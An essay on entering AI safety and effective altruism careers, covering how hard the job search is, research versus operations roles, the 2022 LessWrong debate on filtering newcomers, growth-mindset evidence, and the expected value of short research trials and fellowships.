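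Most of the people interviewed about generalist hiring said or implied that they usually found staff through someone they already knew, which makes the field especially hard to enter from outside. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, while taking courses and going to EA events. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how careers advisers and people at a conference kept telling her that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

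A reader who worked in communications replied that a field desperate for generalists wouldn't make people work unpaid for months, and that people should at least say it needs *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, asked how he could put that in an advertisement without just testing applicants' self-confidence. Someone who feels not smart enough will probably see "highly skilled" and not apply, even if they could do the job.

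### What the search is like

*Thank You For Your Time* (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for high-impact jobs, recruited mostly through EA Slack channels and similar groups, and interviewed 19 of them. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 75 (89%) mentioned something negative, such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Only five mentioned anything positive.

The 89% figure may overstate how many people end up miserable from looking for EA jobs. The survey ran for two months in 2023, so it would have missed many people who had found a job quickly, and unhappy people may have been keener to answer. Job hunting is also unpleasant in most fields. Of the answers about barriers, 15 concerned psychological problems such as low confidence or impostor syndrome, and 19 concerned needing to change fields.

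The interviews are more directly relevant to the usual advice. Some job seekers thought careers organisations should stop pushing people towards operations, because those jobs seemed more competitive than technical ones. Applicants can't see who else has applied, so this is only an impression. But these job seekers had followed the advice, or at least considered it.

*Thank You For Your Time* also estimates that organisations reject between 47 and 124 people for every job, a range it takes from earlier EA Forum posts. The average applicant's chance would then be between 0.8% and 2.1%, lower than the roughly 5% acceptance rate for the summer 2026 MATS programme. Ball's experience suggests that some jobs have attracted more applicants since then.

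*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes 20 applications that took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Eleven of the positions were in operations, management, grantmaking or community work, and the applicant reached the final stage for one of these, head of research operations. A careers adviser later suggested that the employers might have wanted people with operations experience. If so, exceptional exam results would have helped little, and someone with an average degree and five years of running a busy office might have done better.

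### Two ways to end up in the wrong job

Some people probably go into research because it has the most prestige, when they would be better at something else. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives researchers too much status and so drives away people who could start or run organisations. Its writer founded an AI safety organisation and admits having an interest in the matter. Training programmes also steer people towards research. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 for other programmes. They say that people choose research because they can see how to get into it, even when it suits them badly.

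Status is only part of the explanation. Zurek notes that most organisers of university AI safety groups want to become researchers, although they would be well suited to field-building. Many of them study computer science, and technical jobs tend to pay more.

No one seems to have published an account of choosing research for its status and regretting it. Denise Melchin's account of her research assistant job comes closest, but the prestige of EA attracted her rather than that of research.

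The opposite mistake is to take a supporting job only because you have ruled yourself out of research. This would be hard to spot from outside, because a capable operations manager who could have been a good researcher looks like any other. Again, no clear case seems to be on record. *Recovering from Rejection* describes how its writer more or less gave up on direct work after two selective EA organisations turned them down, and assumed they were meant to earn to give. Then they happened to answer an email from 80,000 Hours, which led to a coaching session, and they applied for seven or eight more jobs. One application led to a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the writer puts down to luck because they could easily have deleted the email.

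Earning to give isn't support work, but the reasoning would be the same, and two rejections were very little evidence for it. A person tempted by an operations job could ask whether they would still want it if a research fellowship accepted them. If not, they should probably find out more about their research ability before giving up on research.

### Work outside these organisations

Rethink Charity reported that 607 people in the 2019 EA Survey had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one, while 207 worked at one. Half of those who named a career path named only one. People considering only one path have good reason to consider others, and there are many.

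In 2024 an EA Forum writer estimated that very few of the world's skilled people belong to EA or the closely related LessWrong community. If the two have 10,000 members in the US, which the writer considered a generous assumption, they include about 5,650 of the country's 4.4 million software engineers (0.13%) and 170 of its 1.3 million lawyers (0.01%). The estimate is rough, and the figure for lawyers is based on nine respondents to a LessWrong survey, but the shares would still be small if they were ten times higher. The writer also pointed out that the Gates Foundation alone employed 1,818 people, while all EA organisations together had employed about 650 in 2021.

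The writer mainly argued that EA should consult outside experts more. For someone who can't get an EA job, the numbers also show that most people who are good at their work, including work that helps others, do it outside EA. They don't show that any particular outside job does much good. A lawyer who wants to reduce the risks from AI will still have to find a job at a regulator or company that includes that work.

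Staff at 80,000 Hours say much the same. One replied to Ball that almost all impactful jobs are outside EA organisations, and a commenter on *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for?* (2025) blamed some of the frustration on the belief that a career either does the most good possible or does none. Government is an obvious place to look. Zurek counted 386 vacancies at public institutions, 171 of them outside the UK AI Security Institute. About three-quarters of those 171 listed policy skills, while only 40% listed research.

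Other people need to get away from the problem for a while. One writer told readers who were anxiously cramming AI safety that if they were too stressed, they should step away from direct responsibility for solving alignment. They could do something they loved, or take some burdens off the researchers. The writer argued that people are responsible for results, and that exhausting yourself doesn't produce any. This is sensible, but leaving research won't necessarily bring relief. Zurek says policy jobs can also require working under a lot of stress.

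People can also keep an ordinary job and help in their spare time. People in an EA Forum discussion about what "mediocre" members could do suggested checking the facts in popular posts, visiting charities to see whether they do what they report, and testing new projects and giving feedback. These tasks are useful partly because nobody gets much credit for them. In *Don't Be Bycatch*, AllAmericanBreakfast recommends starting with something small and obvious, such as running a book club or donating 1% of your income, and aiming for 20 years of steady growth instead of instant success.

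Even volunteering can be hard to arrange. One person interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* said that organisations didn't welcome the offer, probably because volunteers need supervision. Volunteering also favours people who can afford to work for nothing. A reader of Marais's post suggested short paid contracts instead, such as writing a communications strategy, so that both sides could find out whether they suited each other. Donating has no application process, and giving a tenth of an ordinary salary can save about one life a year.

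Someone who dreamed of doing alignment research may feel that these other roles are a consolation prize, and sometimes they are. If a person admits to doubting their ability and a friend immediately suggests operations, without asking whether the person is organised or likes working with people, the friend is treating operations as a place for those who weren't good enough. That is unfair to operations staff. It is also wrong, given how few applicants employers consider qualified. Zurek points out that an organisation may be unable to hire more researchers until it finds a good head of operations.

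But an important job may still not be the one a person wanted. Some people come to accept this. One contributor to the discussion about "mediocre" members had spent ten years in normal jobs, most recently as a software tester, and had never worked for an organisation aiming for direct impact. They gave money, enthusiastically followed charity research and went to local events, and said they were very satisfied with what they did for the world. They rarely felt like the least smart person in the room, partly because they didn't care. Another contributor, who was less content, thought it made sense for EA to have many good applicants for each job, but that it was miserable to be one of them after EA had persuaded you that no other job was worth having.

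## Should newcomers be encouraged to try or warned about the odds?

People in effective altruism and AI safety will leave many newcomers disappointed if they persuade too many to try, but discouraging newcomers means losing some who would have done well, probably without ever finding out who. LessWrong users argued about this in November 2022 in the comments on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post by sudo, who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment.

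### The post that started the argument

Sudo was answering *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), posted eight days earlier. In it, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez said they used to encourage nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but had changed their minds. They now wanted 40–60% of alignment researchers to work on "buying time", meaning anything that delays dangerous AI, and thought only about 20% were doing so. A researcher might design tests to persuade an AI company to hold back a model, organise meetings with the company's staff, or write a paper demonstrating a theoretical danger in a real system.

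They thought the best alignment researchers might be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones. If so, a median researcher would achieve far more by giving the best ones an extra month than by doing a month of research. They roughly estimated that each hour spent buying time gains the field 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They also thought six to twelve months of trying often showed whether someone had a reasonable chance of being among the best, and that people without that chance should switch.

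Sudo thought nobody should be so confident about a person after one year, because the person almost certainly hasn't tried every way to improve. Sudo also complained that people in the field treat ability as fixed and easy to judge, and suspected that this was a big cause of burnout.

One commenter thought sudo had been unfair, since the earlier post didn't tell weaker researchers to stop and some of the work it recommended was technical research. Larsen and colleagues had also admitted that feedback in alignment is poor. They thought it was fairly easy to tell who was in the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell who within the top 10% would turn out to be exceptional. This is a serious problem for their advice, because if the exceptional few produce most of the value, whether someone should stay or switch depends on a distinction they can't reliably make.

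People who aren't good enough for research may not be good at buying time either. The LessWrong user habryka predicted that most attempts, especially by people outside the top few per cent, would make things worse. Campaigners might exaggerate to win influence, or make AI sound so powerful that more people wanted to build it. An EA Forum commenter on the same post pointed out that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. By this crude calculation, slowing the larger group would on average be about 100 times less efficient than adding to the smaller one, so a person would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to make up for it.

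### Filtering people or training them

Sudo claimed that no other effective community talks about people this way. A commenter replied that many do, and gave medicine as an example. A US student who doesn't do well in organic chemistry or on the medical school admission test won't become a doctor, and a medical graduate who can't get an internship won't practise. The commenter thought such filters work badly but are necessary, because poor alignment work can easily do more harm than good. Most alignment work in 2022 happened outside institutions with clear filters, so the commenter wanted people to filter themselves to some extent.

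Medical schools, though, test applicants and then spend years training those who pass. People who filter themselves have to rely on their own estimate of their ability, which is usually a poor guide. Another commenter agreed that filtering matters, but guessed that too many people hear "you might not be smart enough" and rule themselves out.

People who want a fellowship also have less need to screen themselves out than they did in 2022, because fellowships are now so selective that an unsuitable applicant will probably just be rejected. Self-screening matters more for people who work alone, and how much depends on what they do. A beginner who makes a mistake reproducing a published experiment mostly wastes their own time, but someone who convinces an AI company to trust a faulty safety test could do real damage.

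A third commenter gave a different reason to filter. If nobody in a field knows how to teach its most important skills, the field can only get competent people by finding those who already have them. The commenter observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on how to reason, and that no second Yudkowsky has appeared. Filtering for exceptional people makes much more sense if each is worth 1,000 others than if each is worth three.

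However, employers say that people can learn research taste by working with a good supervisor, and that there aren't enough supervisors. This shortage also forces programmes to filter, but it should be a less discouraging reason for rejection. Applicants may be rejected because nobody has time to train them, even if they could become good enough.

Even accurate advice can do harm if the wrong person takes it. One commenter who wanted people to try more and worry less added that "the Law of Equal and Opposite Advice" probably applied, meaning some people need to hear the reverse of any good advice. Suppose two people read a blunt warning about the odds. One has abandoned four research projects and is about to borrow money for a fifth. The other has finished a good one but is afraid to show it to anyone. The warning would help the first person, but the second is more likely to act on it.

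Another commenter wasn't persuaded by sudo's complaint that such hints are unkind, arguing that if people truly aren't good enough, their efforts won't help with alignment, however kindly they are treated. Sudo called this a legitimate criticism but argued that most people can improve significantly more than others expect, largely because few people try very hard.

### How much people can improve

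One of the more useful replies to sudo said people have "talent coefficients" that set how fast they improve at each skill. The commenter put their own at 0.1 for basketball, 0.5 for badminton and 1 for drawing, so an hour of drawing practice would gain them ten times as much skill as an hour of basketball. If someone with a coefficient of 1 needs 1,000 hours to become a useful researcher, someone with 0.5 would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and someone with 0.1 would need 10,000 hours, or about five years.

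All three can improve, so sudo is right about that, but the third might still be wise to do something else. The commenter added that real learning is less steady, with quick gains in the first 20 hours or so, and that enjoyment can matter more than talent because people spend more time on things they like.

Original research is hard to practise because it takes so long to learn whether an idea was good. The same commenter had heard from researchers that anything under six months of work is difficult to evaluate, and that one to two years is more realistic. They also passed on johnswentworth's view that people have about five years of bad ideas to get through first. These figures are second-hand, and they don't apply to someone running experiments that a colleague designed. If they are roughly right, a year is too short to judge someone's original research. But a fair attempt would then take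 years, which is a good reason to want a warning beforehand.

Sudo also thought that a community holds people back when it doubts they can improve. Psychologists have tested something similar in schools and universities by teaching students that intelligence can grow, a belief Carol Dweck named a "growth mindset". Two meta-analyses of these programmes, published together in 2023, reached opposite conclusions: Macnamara and Burgoyne's *Do growth mindset interventions impact students' academic achievement?* and one by Burnette and colleagues. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations and shows where each would move a student who started at the 50th percentile.

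| Meta-analysis | Studies included | Effect on achievement | New percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | the six best | 0.02 | 51st |
| Macnamara and Burgoyne | all 63 | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Burnette and colleagues | all 32 that measured achievement | 0.09 | 54th |
| Burnette and colleagues | well-run programmes, for the students expected to benefit most | 0.14 | 56th |

Macnamara and Burgoyne concluded that the apparent benefits probably come from bad study design, poor reporting and bias. Their reply to critics, *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, reports that in 94% of the programmes, students got something besides the mindset lesson that the comparison group didn't. Researchers with a known financial interest were two and a half times as likely to report a benefit. Macnamara and Burgoyne also distrust the 0.14, because the researchers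 in each original study chose which students to count as likely to benefit, perhaps after seeing the results. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* reports a figure of 0.04 for everyone else.

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, objected to asking only whether growth mindset programmes work, when the effects vary so much between groups. They reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data using Burnette and colleagues' method, and found an effect of 0.09 overall and 0.15 for students at risk of doing badly. But Macnamara and Burgoyne found that, besides changing the method, their critics had altered information from 22 of the 63 studies. When Macnamara and Burgoyne applied the new method to their own data, their results hardly changed.

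Gazmuri (2025), in *Can growth mindset interventions improve academic achievement?*, also found problems with Macnamara and Burgoyne's work. Two of their six "best" studies had lost nearly 60% of their participants. Gazmuri reviewed 24 randomised trials with schoolchildren without averaging their results, and the most trustworthy trials showed effects between −0.01 and 0.065.

The newer trials are mostly discouraging. *Perseverance in the classroom* (Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe, 2026) analysed a 2016–17 trial in about 100 English primary schools, where teachers gave eight weeks of growth mindset lessons. The pupils came to believe much more strongly that intelligence can grow (by 0.417 standard deviations) and seemed to enjoy learning slightly more, but their national test scores didn't improve. Some teachers in the comparison schools already knew the ideas, which may have hidden a small benefit.

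Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2026), in *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions*, tested these interventions with nearly 12,000 students at two Canadian universities. The students' situation is closer to that of newcomers to AI safety, because they were at university and some of the interventions tried to make them feel that they belonged. The researchers found no effect on grades or on whether students stayed at university, and no type of student who clearly benefited.

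A longer French programme did slightly better. It gave pupils in disadvantaged middle schools three 55-minute sessions a year for four years, or 11 hours in all, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Students’ Mindset in Improving Educational Outcomes in France*. *The Role of Mindset in Education* (Huillery, Bouguen and colleagues, 2025) found that the programme raised grades by 0.05 standard deviations, and by more among pupils who were already better placed. An earlier US trial, *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (2019), found better grades among lower-achieving students. The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter?* reports that high achievers typically got no boost in Burnette and colleagues' review. Most people who consider AI safety research did well at school, so they may be the wrong audience for this message.

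None of this shows that people can't improve. Students in both groups of a trial keep learning maths, and the trial measures only what a lesson about improvement adds. Teaching and practice are much more likely to help than slogans. But the experiments with job descriptions suggest that encouragement could still affect who applies. A friendlier message might attract capable people who otherwise wouldn't apply, even if it didn't make anyone a better researcher.

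### What a short trial is worth

In 2022 an EA Forum writer argued that most people in EA early in their careers should try technical AI safety research for a few months. The writer reasoned that you can't know whether you would be very good at something until you try it, so you should start with whatever would do the most good if you turned out to be very good at it, then move on to the next best option. They thought people were ruling themselves out by comparing themselves with researchers who merely knew vocabulary that a newcomer could learn in a couple of weeks.

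The writer made an exception for people who had studied reasonably hard for the maths part of the SAT, a US university admission test, and still scored below about the 90th percentile, advising them to skip the attempt. The writer also took seriously the view that only a handful of "super-geniuses" would make a difference, in which case even very good researchers would be better off elsewhere.

An appendix suggested starting with six hours on an open problem about getting an AI to report what it knows. The work might not suit anyone who found these among the worst six hours of their week. The next steps were to learn the basics, summarise some research and study what the leading researchers were working on. The suggested times add up to at least 42 hours, or about a week of full-time work, though learning the basics alone could take 150 hours.

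A short trial can be worthwhile even if success is unlikely. Suppose success would add as much value as 20 ordinary working years. A three-month trial gives up a quarter of an ordinary year, so it breaks even if the chance of success is 0.25 ÷ 20, or 1.25%. The table shows the break-even chance for other trial lengths and sizes of success.

| Length of trial | Success adds 5 years | Success adds 20 years | Success adds 100 years |
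| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Three months | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| One year | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Two years | 40% | 10% | 2% |

For comparison, MATS accepts 5% of applicants and 80% of its alumni work in the field, which suggests that an average applicant has roughly a 4% chance of entering the field this way. But many applicants had already prepared for longer than three months, and having a job in AI safety isn't the same as adding 20 years' worth of value.

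A short trial is most useful when it helps people decide whether to attempt a longer one. Imagine 1,000 people, 50 of whom would succeed after two years, and suppose each success is worth 20 years of ordinary work. If everyone tries for two years, the group gives up 2,000 years of ordinary work and gains the equivalent of 1,000. Now suppose everyone reconsiders after three months, and 40 of the 50 continue but only 190 of the other 950 do. The group then gives up about 650 years and gains 800. If people learn nothing about their chances in those three months, the 230 who continue will be no more talented than the rest, and only 11 or 12 will succeed. The group still gives up about 650 years but gains only about 230.

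If original theory takes a year or two to judge, trying first is a much better idea for engineering and experiments, where results come quickly, than for theory.

These sums also leave out several costs:

- **Mentors' time.** Suppose a supervisor spends 5% of the three months on the newcomer, and the supervisor's time is worth 20 times an ordinary researcher's. That uses up another quarter of an ordinary year, so the break-even chance doubles to 2.5%. If the supervisor's time is worth 100 times as much, it rises to 7.5%.
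- **Crowding.** A successful newcomer may take a place from someone who would have done 90% as much good. Success then adds two years instead of 20, and a three-month trial needs a 12.5% chance. The writer counted only 100–200 people in technical AI safety in 2022, and there are several times as many now.
- **Lost income.** A median full-time US worker who takes three months off without pay loses about $16,000. A person with savings can shrug this off more easily than someone with rent due.
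- **Distress.** The commenter who wished they had given up earlier is a reminder that trying can make people miserable, and they bear that cost themselves while the benefits go mostly to others.

Delaying a career by a year may also lose more than an average year's impact. One commenter thought the 2022 post overestimated this loss because its model treated the arrival of powerful AI within 20 years as certain. The commenter instead assumed a 5% chance each year that AI would make all later work pointless, and productivity that grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. Under these assumptions, a year's delay loses 6.6% of a career's total impact, rather than 10–20%. But even 6.6% of a 40-year career's impact equals that of about two and a half average years, which would make the percentages in the table about two and a half times as high. However, someone who learns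 to program or to understand AI during the trial hasn't wasted all that time, even if they give up research.

In May 2023 the writer withdrew the post's conclusion, though they still stood by much of the reasoning. They now thought policy was more promising, and alignment research less promising, than they had believed, and they recommended AI governance to most people early in their careers. Changing direction would have been much easier for someone who had followed the original advice for three months than for someone who had enrolled in a five-year PhD.

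All these calculations assume that people stop when the trial is over. One commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* said that some people can't, because they believe the world will end unless somebody solves alignment, and a day off feels like a betrayal. These people also believe they aren't good enough to solve it, so neither continuing nor stopping brings relief. Another commenter worried much more about people who do the work out of obligation than about those who are excited by it, since the excited ones may improve and will at least enjoy it. This commenter thought it was fine to try for a month and see whether it felt good. Someone who knows they wouldn't let themselves stop should probably set the end date with a friend before they start.

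### What organisations tell applicants now

The big fellowships now mostly encourage newcomers. MATS invites people to apply even if they don't meet all its criteria, and says that several past fellows had not expected to get in. Anthropic goes further in its fellowship advertisement, citing research that people from under-represented groups are more prone to impostor syndrome and urging readers not to rule themselves out too early.

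This is good advice for a capable person who doubts themselves, especially when the application takes only an hour or two. But MATS's example describes only applicants who were surprised to get in, and presumably many more hopeful applicants were rejected. A programme can welcome people and also tell them the odds, as Pivotal does by publishing its acceptance rate.

Both organisations also try to reach people whom employers might overlook. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that people of all experience levels are welcome and don't need previous work in AI safety, while *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* says the programme will look for talent that the usual routes miss. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. MATS will also consider letting exceptional candidates take part remotely, which might suit the writer in Southeast Asia with the weak passport. Anthropic has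 had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, and has hired over 35% of its past fellows full-time. These policies remove formal barriers, but a student at an unfashionable university still has to hear about the programme and believe that it is open to them.

Programmes have also started to rely more on samples of work. In the latest MATS application round, promising applicants to the experimental track take one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill before they apply to particular mentors. Applicants without a famous referee can use a test to show what they can do, but experienced researchers disagree so often about which proposals are good that any test of taste is likely to misjudge some people. Another AI safety residency, which takes up to 30 people a year, gives shortlisted candidates either an interview or a paid work test. One commenter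 who replied to sudo wanted many more work trials, and wanted people to feel less bad about failing them.

Rejected applicants get less help, and often only a standard letter. MATS lets anyone who applied earlier in 2026 reuse their old answers, which makes reapplying easier but doesn't help them decide whether to do it. Spending ten minutes on written comments for each of the roughly 2,080 people it rejected for summer 2026 would take one person almost nine weeks. Limiting the comments to the roughly 480 who reached the mentors would cut that to two weeks. But the mentors know why they chose someone else, and their time is the field's scarcest resource.
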